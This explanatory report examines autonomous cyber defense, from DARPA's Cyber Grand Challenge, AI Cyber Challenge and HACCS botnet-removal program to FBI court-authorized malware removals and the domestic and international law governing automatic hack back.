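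He thought the people were better at deciding where to look and at inventing new kinds of attack, while the machine was better at exact calculation. At one point, a human team suspected a line of code but could not work out how to exploit it. Mayhem produced an attack in a fraction of a second because it could track a program state too complicated for a person to follow. These results are for software from 2016, before large language models (AI systems trained on huge amounts of text and code) changed how machines search for flaws.

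### What DARPA had authorized in advance

The contest was an unusually complete example of pre-authorization. DARPA approved every attack its rules allowed before the first round, and no person reviewed any of them during play. A system could make at most ten attempts per round against each service of each rival, and it could not flood a rival with traffic. Every action took effect on machines that DARPA controlled.

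A system could attack a rival that had never attacked it, and the scoring rewarded it for doing so. In the terms of the Standing Rules of Engagement, DARPA had in effect declared all six of a system's rivals hostile before the contest began.

This arrangement removed the problem of attribution. Each system named one of six known rivals as the target of each attack, and the network had no uninvolved parties, such as a foreign hospital, that an attack could hit by mistake.

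The teams had also agreed to become targets by entering, and had set up machines for that purpose, so no one had to obtain consent. DARPA's later research on botnets had to deal with computers whose owners had not consented.

The scoring imposed no penalty for disproportionate attacks. Some systems launched generic attacks whenever they lacked a working one, and one guessed at the contents of the secret memory page, succeeding once. Another team's attacks stole the secret data, which scored the point, and then put the rival's program into an endless loop. The loop used up processor time and could slow unrelated services on the same machine, which on a hospital's server might be essential. Price and colleagues called the tactic "a clever hack" and did not measure how much harm it did.

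A successful attack in the contest lowered the rival's score but did not reach the system producing that rival's attacks, so those attacks continued. The contest therefore offers no evidence on whether striking back stops an intruder.

The contest shows that machines could find flaws, write attacks and choose among responses in minutes without human help. Ko (2020), a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Queensland, says in the chapter *Cyber Autonomy* that it proved cyber autonomy is feasible. Ko distinguishes cyber autonomy from hack back. The distinction holds for patching but is less clear for the 2016 machines, which also attacked their rivals. A machine that can write a working attack already has one of the hardest parts of hack back. It would still need a reliable way to identify the target and permission to attack it.

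### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran a successor contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, with a federal health research agency from 2023 to 2025. It did not include attacks on opponents. Contestants again built systems that worked without human help, but these systems could also use large language models from AI companies. They had to find and patch flaws in real open-source software. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, contrasts this software with the simplified programs and "contrived computer architecture" of 2016.

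In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) examined the finalists' code and the competition's records. In the final, seven systems worked for about 143 hours on 53 software projects, including the web transfer tool curl and the network analyzer Wireshark. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. A system might scan a whole program, as a developer would before a release, or only a set of recent changes.

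A patch earned three to six points, and a proof of vulnerability earned one or two. The proof was now just an input that made a program misbehave, and no system used it against an opponent. Submissions lost value over time, so a last-minute patch was worth half as much as an immediate one.

DARPA announced the results in August 2025. They were much better than in 2016, although the two contests used different software and cannot be compared directly. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43. They submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes, and the average cost per task was about $152. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for flaws of this kind. Team Atlanta, which included researchers from Georgia Tech and Samsung, won $4 million.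 Trail of Bits came second and Theori third.

Those 43 patches are the combined total of seven systems, so a company that installed only one system should expect it to repair fewer flaws. Most of the planted flaws also imitated historical ones, which may be easier to recognize than a new kind of mistake.

The 2026 study's most useful finding for pre-authorized patching concerns what triggers a patch. In the semifinal, a system had to prove a flaw before it could get credit for patching it, which disadvantaged systems that were good at repairing flaws but poor at finding them. DARPA dropped the requirement for the final and tested each patch against every team's proofs. Zhang and colleagues found that one finalist, Lacrosse, passed suspected flaws to its patching software without trying to write proofs for them with a language model. In a live network, such a system could repair a flaw sooner,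 as the Heartbleed result of 2016 also suggests, but it would change working software because of flaws that were only suspected.

The scoring penalized mistakes lightly. A system whose submissions were only 50 percent accurate lost 6 percent of its points for that project. This makes sense in a contest meant to encourage new techniques, where the organizers can discard a bad patch. An operator would need a much stricter limit before letting software patch a running hospital system. Even a correct patch might require a restart at a bad moment, so defensive software in a live network needs its own rule for weighing disruption against risk.

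Writing the patch is also only part of the delay. Ko divides the delay into the time to disclose a flaw, develop a patch and install it, and cites an average of 39 days for installation alone in 2018. Software that writes a patch in 45 minutes does not shorten the installation time unless someone has authorized it to install the patch. The AI Cyber Challenge did not automatically install patches for the real flaws it found. DARPA reported those flaws to the software's maintainers.

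## Removing malware from other people's computers

In the 2016 contest, DARPA controlled every machine that an attack could reach. But most computers in a botnet belong to people who have attacked nobody and don't know about the infection, so removing the malware remotely means acting on bystanders' machines. In 2017 DARPA began looking for autonomous software that could do this. The FBI has done it several times with much simpler software and a court's approval.

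### DARPA's botnet program

DARPA asked for proposals for the program, called HACCS, in August 2017. The call, *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyber-adversary Systems (HACCS)* (2017), explains that better security on military networks would not be enough, because most botnet computers are in neutral networks, or "gray space". Existing ways of cleaning them up took too much time and money. The new technology therefore had to work "even if the owners of botnet-conscripted networks are unaware of the infection" and take no part in removing it.

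Some research teams would find infected networks from their traffic and work out which devices and software each one contained. Others would create ways into those networks through publicly known flaws that the owners had not fixed. The remaining teams would build software agents that entered through those flaws, moved from device to device until they reached the infected one, and disabled the malware. If an agent couldn't get into the infected device, it might use a neighboring device to block the malware's communications. A separate contractor would combine the parts.

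DARPA wanted the teams to characterize 80 percent of the world's internet addresses and detect botnets with 95 percent accuracy by the end of the four-year program. The accuracy target does not separate missed infections from false alarms. If it allowed 5 percent of the networks identified as infected to be clean, an operation against 700,000 networks would break into 35,000 clean ones. DARPA wanted an agent to shut itself down when it found no botnet, but it would already have broken into the network by then.

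Safety was a large part of the research. Teams had to minimize side effects and measure any they could not avoid. Agents needed "rules of operation" that limited where they could go and specified when they had to stop. By the last phase, DARPA wanted teams to have demonstrated agents in 10,000 simulated networks, verified 95 percent of the agents' code and formally verified the rules of operation. Formal verification means proving mathematically that software meets a specification.

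The program left the hardest decisions to whoever wrote those rules. In *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems*, the program's manager, Keromytis (2017), answered questions from possible bidders. When one asked whether the neutral networks included critical infrastructure such as the electrical grid, Keromytis said they did, and that the rules of operation would determine whether and how to act there. Another asked whether true cyber defense required authorization for offensive operations. Keromytis answered that doctrine, operational authority and law were outside the program's technical scope. DARPA would hand the technology to partners who already had legal authority to use it.

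His slides listed Welchia, the 2003 counter-worm, as one reason to think that acting on individual botnet computers was possible but "unreliable and unsafe". HACCS was an attempt to make the same basic idea safe enough for a government to use.

DARPA awarded $8.7 million to Systems & Technology Research and $7.5 million to Arizona State University, according to ExecutiveBiz. Kudu Dynamics received another $7.9 million (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Kudu Dynamics joins DARPA trusted computing project to devise cyber security*). The program was still running in the summer of 2020, when DARPA's acting director, Peter Highnam, told reporters that the speed of cyber operations had made AI necessary (Janes, 2020). The figures for accuracy and verified code are DARPA's targets, so they don't show how safe the agents turned out to be.

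### Coreflood and the Exchange servers

The FBI's removals have mostly relied on a working line of communication to the malware, which HACCS did not assume. Infected computers regularly contact a server for instructions, so if the government controls that server, it can send its own instructions.

In the Coreflood takedown of April 2011, the government used a command that made the malware stop running. It could send the command without the computer owners' permission, according to eWeek's *FBI Shuts Down Coreflood Botnet, Zombies Transmitting Financial Data*. Coreflood started again whenever a computer rebooted, so a substitute server had to repeat the command, as eWeek's *Microsoft, FBI Reprogram Botnet to Remove Coreflood Permanently* explains. Barry Greene, president of the nonprofit that ran the substitute servers, told Krebs on Security that officials "didn't want to do the uninstall,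 just exit", an approach he called "baby steps".

The FBI later uninstalled Coreflood from 19,000 computers, but only after their owners had consented in writing. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI says Coreflood botnet now a mere trickle* cites an FBI agent's testimony that the botnet had shrunk by more than 95 percent. The agent credited the substitute server, notices to victims, and the work of internet providers and antivirus companies. The FBI had given 25 providers the information they needed to warn their customers.

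Ten years later, the FBI deleted malicious files from other people's servers without first telling the owners or getting their consent, according to TechTarget's *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers*. In early 2021, hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a program that runs email servers, and left behind web shells, which are scripts that let an intruder return. The FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency published a warning on March 10. Many owners removed the web shells, but hundreds remained on US servers at the end of the month, according to the FBI. In April the FBI copied the remaining web shells it could reach and sent a command through each one that made the server delete it. Hunton's *Court Authorizes FBI to Remove Web Shells from Compromised Microsoft Exchange Servers* (2021) notes that the FBI designed the command to delete only the web shell.

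The operation cleaned hundreds of computers but did not patch Exchange or expel hackers who had moved further into a network. The Justice Department warned owners that they might still have to do both. If an owner did nothing, hackers could break into the server again through the same flaw.

### Qakbot and PlugX

The Qakbot operation of August 2023 was far larger. Qakbot's operators sold access to infected computers to ransomware gangs and others. In an affidavit published by the Justice Department (2023), an FBI agent estimated that the botnet had about 700,000 computers worldwide, including 200,000 in the United States. Each one tried to contact the botnet's servers every one to four minutes.

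The FBI had obtained the botnet's encryption keys. It planned to use them to take over the lowest tier of servers, which were victims' computers, and lock the operators out. When an infected computer next checked for instructions, an FBI server would send it a command to download a program that disconnected it from the botnet.

The agent told the court that the FBI had tested its software extensively and examined the source code to make sure it would affect nothing else on the computers. The warrant gave the FBI 14 days for the operation and let it delay notifying owners for 30 days. The FBI could copy encryption keys, server lists and routing information but not the contents of personal files. Its program left in place any other malware that had arrived through Qakbot, including ransomware.

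PlugX was spying software used by hackers who, according to the FBI, were paid by the Chinese government. French police had gained control of the server that sent commands to one version of it. That version had a built-in self-delete command, which the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* describes step by step. The command deleted the malware's files and the settings that restarted it, stopped the program, and then erased the program and its folder. The FBI tested the command and found that it did not affect legitimate files or functions.

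When an infected computer contacted the server, the FBI and the French police first asked for its internet address, which gives a rough location. They sent the self-delete command only if the computer was in the United States. The FBI obtained the first warrant in August 2024 and renewed it about every two weeks. The Justice Department announced that the operation had removed PlugX from about 4,258 US computers and networks by the time the ninth warrant expired on January 3, 2025.

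The court let the FBI delay notifying victims while it worked through the infected machines. The FBI planned to send the warrant to the victims' internet providers afterward, ask them to forward it to their customers, and post a public notice on its website.

### The removals of 2026

Removing PlugX did not change a computer's ordinary settings, but operations on hijacked routers have. In 2024 the FBI deleted malicious files from routers that Russian military intelligence was using and changed the routers' firewall rules to block remote management. The Justice Department described that change as reversible.

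In April 2026 the FBI acted against the same Russian agency in Operation Masquerade. The Russians had broken into TP-Link routers and changed their domain name system (DNS) settings. DNS translates a website's name into an address, so the changes let the Russians send selected users to fake login pages. According to the Justice Department, the FBI sent the routers commands that collected evidence, restored legitimate DNS settings and blocked the method the Russians had originally used to break in.

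The government tested the commands on the affected router hardware and software, with help from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Owners could reverse the changes with the reset button, and the FBI worked with internet providers to notify the owners. The Justice Department said the routers were in more than 23 states but gave no total. iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* puts the number in the thousands and reports that the FBI got into the routers by the same method as the Russians. Masquerade is the closest of these operations to HACCS in its method of entry, although the FBI chose the commands beforehand.

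The most recent removal targeted Gootloader, malware that gave ransomware gangs a way into their victims' networks. On November 12, 2026, the Justice Department announced in *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) that it had removed the malware, with court authorization, from more than 100 servers, including hacked WordPress sites. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit, helped internet providers find and notify victims. The FBI's *Gootloader Malware Using SEO Poisoning and Compromised Websites to Gain Initial Access* (2026) reports that the bureau had identified more than 1,000 infected WordPress sites by October. Cybernews' *Europol disrupts Gootloader, two other major malware operations* reports that investigators in the wider international operation helped clean 681 websites.

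Governments can also disrupt a botnet without sending a removal command. The Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* describes one such operation. From around the beginning of September 2026, the security company CrowdStrike diverted the botnet's communications while police in several countries acted against its domains. Shadowserver again worked with internet providers to find infected computers and help their owners clean them. This is less intrusive than deleting files remotely, but it depends on owners receiving the message and acting on it.

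### One judge, many districts

The Justice Department acted against the Coreflood botnet partly through a civil case, suing its operators and winning a temporary restraining order, then a preliminary injunction extending it (Justice Department, *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction in Size*). At the time, federal magistrate judges could generally approve searches only within their own district, so warrants were poorly suited to a botnet spread across the country.

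A 2016 amendment to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs search warrants, removed that obstacle. A judge in any district where activities related to the crime may have occurred can now approve remote access to computers in other districts. For botnets, the rule sets these conditions:

- The investigation must concern a violation of the part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act that covers damage to computers.
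- The computers to be searched must be "protected computers" that someone has damaged without authorization.
- They must be in five or more districts.

A large botnet easily meets these conditions. In the Qakbot application, the FBI argued that the computers were protected because they were connected to the internet, and that they were damaged because the malware had impaired their data and programs. It listed ten districts where it had found infections.

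The rule's wording fits the removals less well, because it allows the government to search computers and "seize or copy" information but does not mention deleting malware, installing software or changing settings. In the PlugX case, the FBI treated deletion as seizing the malware, which it considered an instrument of the crime. This reading is reasonable, since the hackers lost the use of the program.

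The Qakbot operation stretched the idea of seizure further. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2023) lists only data, such as keys and addresses, as items to seize. The FBI's new software appears instead in the affidavit, which the judge made part of the warrant. Resetting a router's DNS settings is even further from an ordinary seizure, because its main purpose is to repair the router.

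### What the judge approves

A PlugX warrant had all four parts of a pre-authorization. The table compares it with the kind of agent DARPA wanted.

| Part | PlugX warrant | HACCS agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An infected computer contacts the server and reports a US address | Analysis of traffic and devices points to a botnet in the network |
| Permitted actions | Ask for the address, then send one self-delete command | Enter, move between devices and neutralize the malware, within rules of operation |
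| Place of effect | Infected computers in the United States | The infected network, possibly including clean devices |
| Duty to stop and report | Stop after 14 days unless a judge renews; report to the court and notify owners | Stop when the malware is neutralized or the agent finds none |

The warrant covered any US computer that had this version of PlugX and contacted the server, including one infected the day after the judge signed it. The FBI could therefore repeat the same command thousands of times without asking the judge about each machine. The judge could reasonably approve all those uses together because the malware and the command were the same each time, and the FBI had already tested what the command would do.

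The renewals also gave the court a chance to let the operation lapse if a judge had doubts. In the ninth application, the FBI reported that it had sent the command to thousands of addresses and was still disinfecting computers at a steady rate.

As with Coreflood, the operation moved quickly only after slow preparation. The preparation time was acceptable for PlugX, which had been infecting computers for years, but would have been far too long for NotPetya. The warrants are therefore better suited to cleaning up a known botnet than to stopping a new attack.

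A judge would find a HACCS agent harder to evaluate than the PlugX command, because the agent would choose its own route through a network that nobody had fully mapped. The judge could read the agent's rules beforehand, but not its commands. Suppose one rule barred the agent from medical devices. A formal proof might show that the agent never enters a device it has classified as medical, but not that it could recognize an unfamiliar infusion pump. A judge who approved the agent would be relying on its ability to interpret what it found, which the PlugX command did not need to do.

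The agent's route also creates a legal problem. DARPA was interested in using uninfected devices to reach an infected one nearby. The botnet provision of Rule 41 applies to computers that someone has damaged, so it does not seem to cover breaking into a clean printer to reach the infected laptop beside it. The government would need other legal authority to break into the printer.

### Consent and side effects

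The most basic objection is that the owners never agreed to the removal. The Justice Department's main answer is that a judge approved it, under limits that protected the contents of people's files. It also argues that owners are typically unaware of the infection and that telling them too early would help the hackers. In the PlugX case, the FBI warned that publicity could lead the hackers to change the malware and do more damage to the remaining victims.

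The need for secrecy is a good reason to delay notice while an operation is under way, but a less convincing reason never to ask owners for consent. The Exchange flaws were already public when the FBI acted, and it acted because some owners still hadn't responded after a month of government urging. Secrecy had little to do with it, so the case for overriding those owners has to rest on the harm that an intruder could do through their servers. Coreflood shows that asking can work on a fairly large scale, although the 19,000 consents were a small share of a botnet with hundreds of thousands of computers.

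Some owners probably never learn, even afterwards, that the FBI was on their computers. The rule requires officers only to make "reasonable efforts" to notify them. An internet provider may ignore the FBI's request to tell its customers, and one IP address can serve a whole household or company.

Techdirt's *FBI, Federal Judge Agree Fighting Botnets Means Allowing The FBI To Remotely* (2023) objected to the breadth of the Qakbot warrant. Techdirt argued that it was unclear how the FBI had decided which computers were infected, and that the warrant seemed to allow a mass intrusion first and a check for infections afterwards. The affidavit largely answers this objection. Only a computer with Qakbot had the keys to communicate with the botnet's servers, so a successful connection identified it as infected. CRclean, the 2001 counter-worm that waited for Code Red to attack it, relied on similar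 evidence. But the judge had to rely on the FBI's account of the technology, because no owner was there to dispute it.

The department responds to concerns about side effects mainly by citing its tests. The tests are reassuring when a command affects only the malware, as the PlugX command did, but no laboratory can reproduce every combination of software on 200,000 home and office computers. The claim that an operation did no harm usually comes from the agencies that carried it out, and owners who don't know about the operation are unlikely to connect a later fault with it.

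Changing settings is riskier than deleting malware, because the wrong DNS settings can stop a router's users from loading websites. The reset button in Operation Masquerade was therefore a sensible safeguard. But an owner who pressed the button would presumably also undo the FBI's protection and might leave the router open to the Russians again.

### Machines in other countries

A US warrant provides little authority to remove malware from computers abroad. In the Qakbot affidavit, the FBI described a file that victims' computers "throughout the world" would download, but the warrant covered only those in the United States. About 500,000 of the infected computers were in other countries. The published affidavit, which is partly redacted, gives no legal basis for acting on those computers. Other governments may have approved the operation separately.

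The FBI was more careful about location with PlugX and checked each IP address before sending the command, but an IP address shows only roughly where a computer is. In the Coreflood case, the United States sent a request under a legal assistance treaty, and Estonian police seized several additional servers, according to an FBI declaration filed in court (Justice Department, 2011).

This problem would have come up constantly for HACCS, because most botnet computers are outside US jurisdiction, as Keromytis noted in his slides. Checking the address where an agent enters a network would not be enough, because the agent can move and a company's network can span several countries. An agent that entered through an office in Ohio might follow the malware to a computer in Germany without any official having decided to act there.

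## When international law permits an automatic response abroad

Beyond the reach of a domestic warrant, whether one government may disable a computer in another's territory depends mainly on international law.

Suppose someone in state C uses a server in state B to flood a power company in state A with traffic. Two seconds after the flood begins, a defensive system that A's government operates gets into the server and disables it. A minister signed a standing order for such responses months ago, but no official looked at this attack. A is still responsible for the result, because a government cannot pass its responsibility to software.

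*Malicious Cyber Operations* (Schweighofer, Brunner and Zanol, 2020) examines three legal grounds for a hack back: countermeasures, self-defense and necessity. B's consent would be a fourth. The UN Charter governs self-defense. The conditions for the other three are in the *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (UN General Assembly, 2001), written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat many of them as customary law, which arises from what states do and accept as binding.

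Lawyers also consult the Tallinn Manual 2.0, in which two groups of experts set out how existing law applies to cyber operations. Schmitt (2017), the general editor, describes its 154 rules and commentary as a tool for analysis. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence in Tallinn invited the experts, but the manual is not legally binding.

The same centre has studied defenses that act without a person, and Liivoja and Väljataga (2021) collected papers on the subject in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*. In an earlier study, Liivoja and two colleagues defined an autonomous cyber capability as one that performs a task "without requiring real-time interaction with a human operator". This definition covers both A's system, which follows a fixed rule, and software that chooses among responses. In *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help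 against malicious cyber operations*, Stroppa then examined how each legal ground applies to this kind of defense.

### Whether A has broken a rule

A needs a justification only if disabling the server would otherwise be unlawful. The most obvious ground for calling it unlawful is that it violates B's sovereignty, but lawyers disagree about whether sovereignty is a rule that a state can break.

*Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold* (Margulies, 2020) summarizes the dispute over sovereignty without taking sides. Michael Schmitt and Liis Vihul argue that sovereignty is a rule, and that an incursion can violate it without amounting to a use of force. Gary Corn and Robert Taylor argue that it is a principle underlying other rules, so a fleeting or marginal incursion breaks no rule. Jeremy Wright, then the UK's attorney general, took a similar position in 2018,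 saying that respect for sovereignty creates no specific rule beyond the ban on intervening in another state's affairs.

On Wright's view, A may not need a justification, because unlawful intervention involves coercing a state over matters it is entitled to decide for itself, and shutting down one rented server doesn't force B's government to do anything. If Schmitt and Vihul are right, however, A has probably violated B's sovereignty by putting the server out of action.

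Intrusions that do no damage are contentious too. According to Stroppa, most scholars think that peacetime spying through networks is lawful, though Russell Buchan observes that states tend to treat it as a violation of sovereignty. Many scholars would see no breach if A's system only copied the attacker's instructions from the server, but damaging data in the process would probably be a breach.

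A can avoid the dispute by acting only on its own networks. Refusing traffic from B is retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act. It requires no proof of who was responsible and no prior notice. Stroppa concludes that retorsion is the only one of these responses that a state might leave to autonomous software, and only cautiously. One of her examples is riskier than filtering. In it, software gains access to an adversary's network but does nothing with that access until people decide how to respond. That would save time, but many governments would object to the break-in itself.

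### Consent

B's consent would be the simplest justification. Under article 20, valid consent makes an otherwise wrongful act lawful toward the state that gave it, if the act stays within the limits of that consent. A and B could agree that each may disable a server in the other's territory for up to an hour, with immediate notice, if the server floods a power company with traffic. A would not need C's consent, because the response affects no computer in C.

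Software could check most of these conditions. It can recognize a flood, restrict itself to one method, keep time and send a notice. Location is harder to confirm from an internet address alone. The consent must come from someone authorized to give it on B's behalf. A hosting company's permission might help A under B's computer crime laws, but it would not count as consent from B's government.

The drawback is that the attacker chooses the server. An operator who knows which countries have agreements with A can rent one somewhere else.

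### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that an injured state takes to make another state comply with its international obligations. Article 22 excuses the act if it meets the conditions in articles 49 to 53.

| Article | Condition | What software could check |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | The target state has committed a wrongful act against the injured state | The flood and its immediate source, but not who is legally responsible |
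| 49 | The measure aims to make that state comply, is temporary and is reversible as far as possible | Whether it is using a method and time limit that officials chose beforehand |
| 50 | The measure involves no force and respects basic human rights and other fundamental rules | Whether the method and target are on an approved list |
| 51 | The measure is commensurate with the injury, considering its gravity and the rights involved | Some of the injury, such as lost connections |
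| 52 | The injured state has called for compliance, given notice and offered to negotiate | Whether officials have recorded these steps |
| 53 | The measure ends once the other state complies | Whether hostile traffic has stopped |

In this case, the countermeasure argument fails regardless of most of these conditions, because a countermeasure excuses a breach only toward the state responsible for the original wrong. Even if A could prove within two seconds that C's government ordered the flood, C's misconduct would not release A from its obligations to B, where the server is located. Stroppa warns about countermeasures that spread through networks into third states, and this one would start in a third state.

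States have a duty, usually called due diligence, not to knowingly let others use their territory to harm another state. B has not failed in that duty merely because a server in its territory started flooding A two seconds ago. If A had reported the server last week and B had ignored the report, A might have grounds for a countermeasure against B.

If the server is in C, A still has to establish that C's government is responsible. Under article 8, a private person's conduct counts as the state's if the person acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The software can identify the machine sending the packets, but proof of who gave the orders may come from a bank record or an intercepted conversation.

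Attribution is hard for people even when they have much more time. Floods of traffic hit Estonia for several weeks in 2007. Seviş and Seker (2019) report in *Cyber Warfare* that the Estonian foreign minister immediately blamed Russia, but specialists from NATO and the European Commission could not find enough evidence that the Kremlin had taken part. After the 2016 hack of the Democratic National Committee, the US government did not publicly blame Russia until October 7, according to *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0*. Governments may know the culprit before they say so. Even so, the law does not hold A to a lower standard because it had to act quickly.

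States take countermeasures at their own risk. If state A blames the wrong state, Stroppa writes, its purported countermeasure is itself a breach of international law. Snowden's example of the Russian hospital would be such a case. A's confidence in its software would not make the mistaken response a lawful countermeasure.

The Tallinn Manual also makes an automatic hack back difficult. Its glossary treats hack back as action against an identified source. Its experts recognized that cyber exchanges can be fast, but according to Margulies they still wanted a "full assessment" before a countermeasure, including a map of the target system and a review of intelligence. A system that acts in two seconds can meet that standard only if people have done most of the assessment beforehand.

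### Notice and urgency

Under Article 52, an injured state must first call on the responsible state to meet its obligations, then give notice of its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate. It may take "urgent countermeasures" without the notice and offer, but this exception does not mention the initial call. Stroppa therefore concludes that A may have to call on C to stop even in an emergency, though she notes that some scholars, including Carlo Focarelli, doubt that this call is mandatory.

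A's software could send a message one second before disabling the server, but nobody in C could act on it in time. After an initial attack, it would be more sensible for A to call on C to stop, and to rely on that call if C resumes the same campaign. This would allow a quick response to later floods but not to the first.

Canada, Israel, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States have stressed the importance of urgent countermeasures in cyberspace. Urgency still depends on the facts of each case, so a standing order could not declare every flood urgent. Schmitt accepts that autonomous systems could help in emergencies but thinks the state should still have to argue convincingly that it needed to act without notice. When the software acts, it should therefore record what is happening to the power company.

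If an ally ran the defense for A, the law would be even less clear, because Article 54 leaves open whether states other than the injured one may take countermeasures.

### Proportionality and reversibility

Article 51 does not require A's response to match the attack exactly. The leading example is an arbitration over air travel. France refused to let an American airline switch to a smaller plane in London on its route from San Francisco to Paris, and the United States threatened to stop all Air France flights from Paris to Los Angeles. The tribunal found that the threat was not clearly disproportionate, and said that proportionality could at best be judged "by approximation".

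A therefore has some latitude, but it still has to weigh what the shutdown affects. Shutting down the server in C for an hour seems modest if it hosts only the attacker's tools, but could do more harm than the flood if the server also runs a hospital's appointment system. Both cases would involve a single internet address, so the software could not distinguish them unless A had already investigated the server.

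Reversibility is easier to build in. A could have its software stop a program that restarts when the owner reboots, and forbid the software to delete files. Margulies cautions that even a reversible disruption can have irreversible consequences, since an investor who loses access to a market for an afternoon may miss a trade that can't be made later. The Tallinn experts disagreed about how strict this condition is. Most thought a state could choose any reversible countermeasure, while a few wanted it to choose the one least likely to worsen the dispute.

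Deciding when to end the response is also difficult. Once A has disabled the server, the flood stops whether or not C has decided to comply, so the software cannot use the end of the flood to detect compliance. A fixed time limit would at least let A restore the server and see whether the attack resumes.

### The plea of necessity

Necessity would let A breach an obligation to B without having to show who is responsible for the threat. Under article 25, the breach must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of B or of the international community. A cannot rely on necessity if it contributed to the situation or if the obligation itself rules out that defense.

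Necessity suits this case better than countermeasures do, because A does not need to know who controls the server or whether C's government is involved, and B can be innocent. The Tallinn experts thought necessity could apply when an attack on critical infrastructure might severely affect a country's security, economy, public health, safety or environment. An attack that threatened the electricity supply could qualify, but one that only stopped customers from paying their bills online would not.

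A is least likely to meet the "only way" condition. A's system might filter the flood, or A's internet providers might drop it before it reaches the company. If either would work in time, A is not permitted to disable the server. Software can test this by filtering first and checking whether the company still controls its equipment, though the test may take longer than two seconds. The peril must also be "objectively established and not merely apprehended as possible", so a forecast that the flood might grow would not be enough.

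Software is worse at judging B's interests. The server might also dispatch B's ambulances, and the hostile traffic wouldn't show that. Stroppa doubts that software could recognize a threat to A's own essential interests either. A government could help by listing its most important power stations in advance, but whether a particular attack endangers an essential interest still depends on the circumstances.

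France treats invoking necessity as a political decision to be made case by case and says any action must be peaceful. The Tallinn Manual's experts could not agree on whether necessity could ever justify force. Schaller (2017), in *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, has doubts about the manual's account of necessity. Japan included necessity in a 2021 statement of its legal position, and its 2025 law on disabling attacking servers relies on rules like these.

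### Self-defense against an armed attack

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against other states. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs" and requires a state using that right to report immediately to the Security Council. Software could send the report, but deciding whether an armed attack has occurred is much harder.

The International Court of Justice reserves the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects. The Tallinn experts consider a cyber operation an armed attack if it kills or seriously injures a number of people or causes significant physical damage, but not if it only briefly interrupts a non-essential service. States disagree about the cases in between. Estonia, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom have required injury, death or physical damage, while France,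 Norway and Singapore have said that some severe attacks on critical infrastructure might be enough. The United States takes the broadest position, that the right of self-defense potentially applies to any illegal use of force.

Under these views, a flood that takes down the power company's website is not an armed attack, except perhaps under the American one if "force" is read very broadly. A flood that caused a long blackout in winter might be one. But after two seconds the blackout has not happened, so A would have to claim that it was imminent.

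The Tallinn experts would allow self-defense against an imminent attack in the "last feasible window of opportunity", when waiting would leave the state unable to defend itself effectively. A machine could act within that window, but could not easily identify it as the last one. Some states and scholars still dispute whether there is any right to act before an attack.

Self-defense must also be necessary, proportionate and close in time to the attack. The software's speed helps only with the last requirement. If the attacker is not working for B, most of the Tallinn experts would permit action in B when B is unable or unwilling to stop the attack. A minority would require B's consent or the Security Council's authorization. Two seconds is too short for B to show whether it is able and willing to stop the attack.

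A use of force can also fall short of an armed attack. As Roff argued in her Duck of Minerva article on MonsterMind, a strike back might be a prohibited use of force even if it caused no deaths or property damage. Most states hold that a victim of force short of an armed attack cannot respond with force. A would have to use a milder response, and temporarily shutting down one server probably is milder. If so, A doesn't need the exceptional right to use force.

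### Deciding before the attack

Margulies, a law professor at Roger Williams University, is more willing than Stroppa to let a state prepare an autonomous response. He imagines an all-out attack on a country's power grid, in which a delay of minutes could leave the country helpless. It might not have time to check whether its firewalls had held or whether a milder response would work. He would therefore let the country test its defenses and milder options beforehand, set its software to recognize an all-out attack, and respond immediately.

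This flexibility has limits. If officials find malicious emails addressed to power plant employees, they have time to warn the employees and search the network, so using force at once would be neither necessary nor proportionate. If an attack damages machinery at one defense plant, the victim might respond against several of the attacker's defense plants, but it could not lawfully destroy the attacker's whole power grid.

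Margulies would give victims a "margin of appreciation", meaning some deference when a response goes modestly beyond the original harm. In return, they would have to take feasible precautions:

- gather intelligence on an adversary's networks before an attack
- use more than one system or sensor, including one that watches the software that acts
- help repair the damage, including in third states
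- regularly review how the software performs.

If one of these precautions would halve civilian disruption without reducing the benefit, he would consider the avoidable half excessive. He acknowledges that parts of this proposal describe what he thinks the law should become rather than current law.

His first precaution is the most contentious. In one example, a country plants malware in a rival's government networks so that the malware can observe an attack starting, identify the rival as responsible and strike back. This would help only against rivals whose networks the country had already penetrated. In the power company case, the malware might reveal an order from C's government, but not an operator working alone. If C discovered the malware, it could also reasonably mistake it for preparation for an attack.

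Stroppa objects that responsibility, necessity and proportionality depend on facts that nobody can write into a program beforehand. She is right when an unfamiliar attacker uses an unfamiliar server. But when officials know the attacker, have studied the server and have tested the response, they can do much of the assessment earlier, as Margulies argues. Neither argument removes A's need to justify its action to B.

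Governments have since become more interested in these systems. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the US promised to use AI agents to "securely scale network defense and disruption", according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. Disruption abroad would still need a legal basis.

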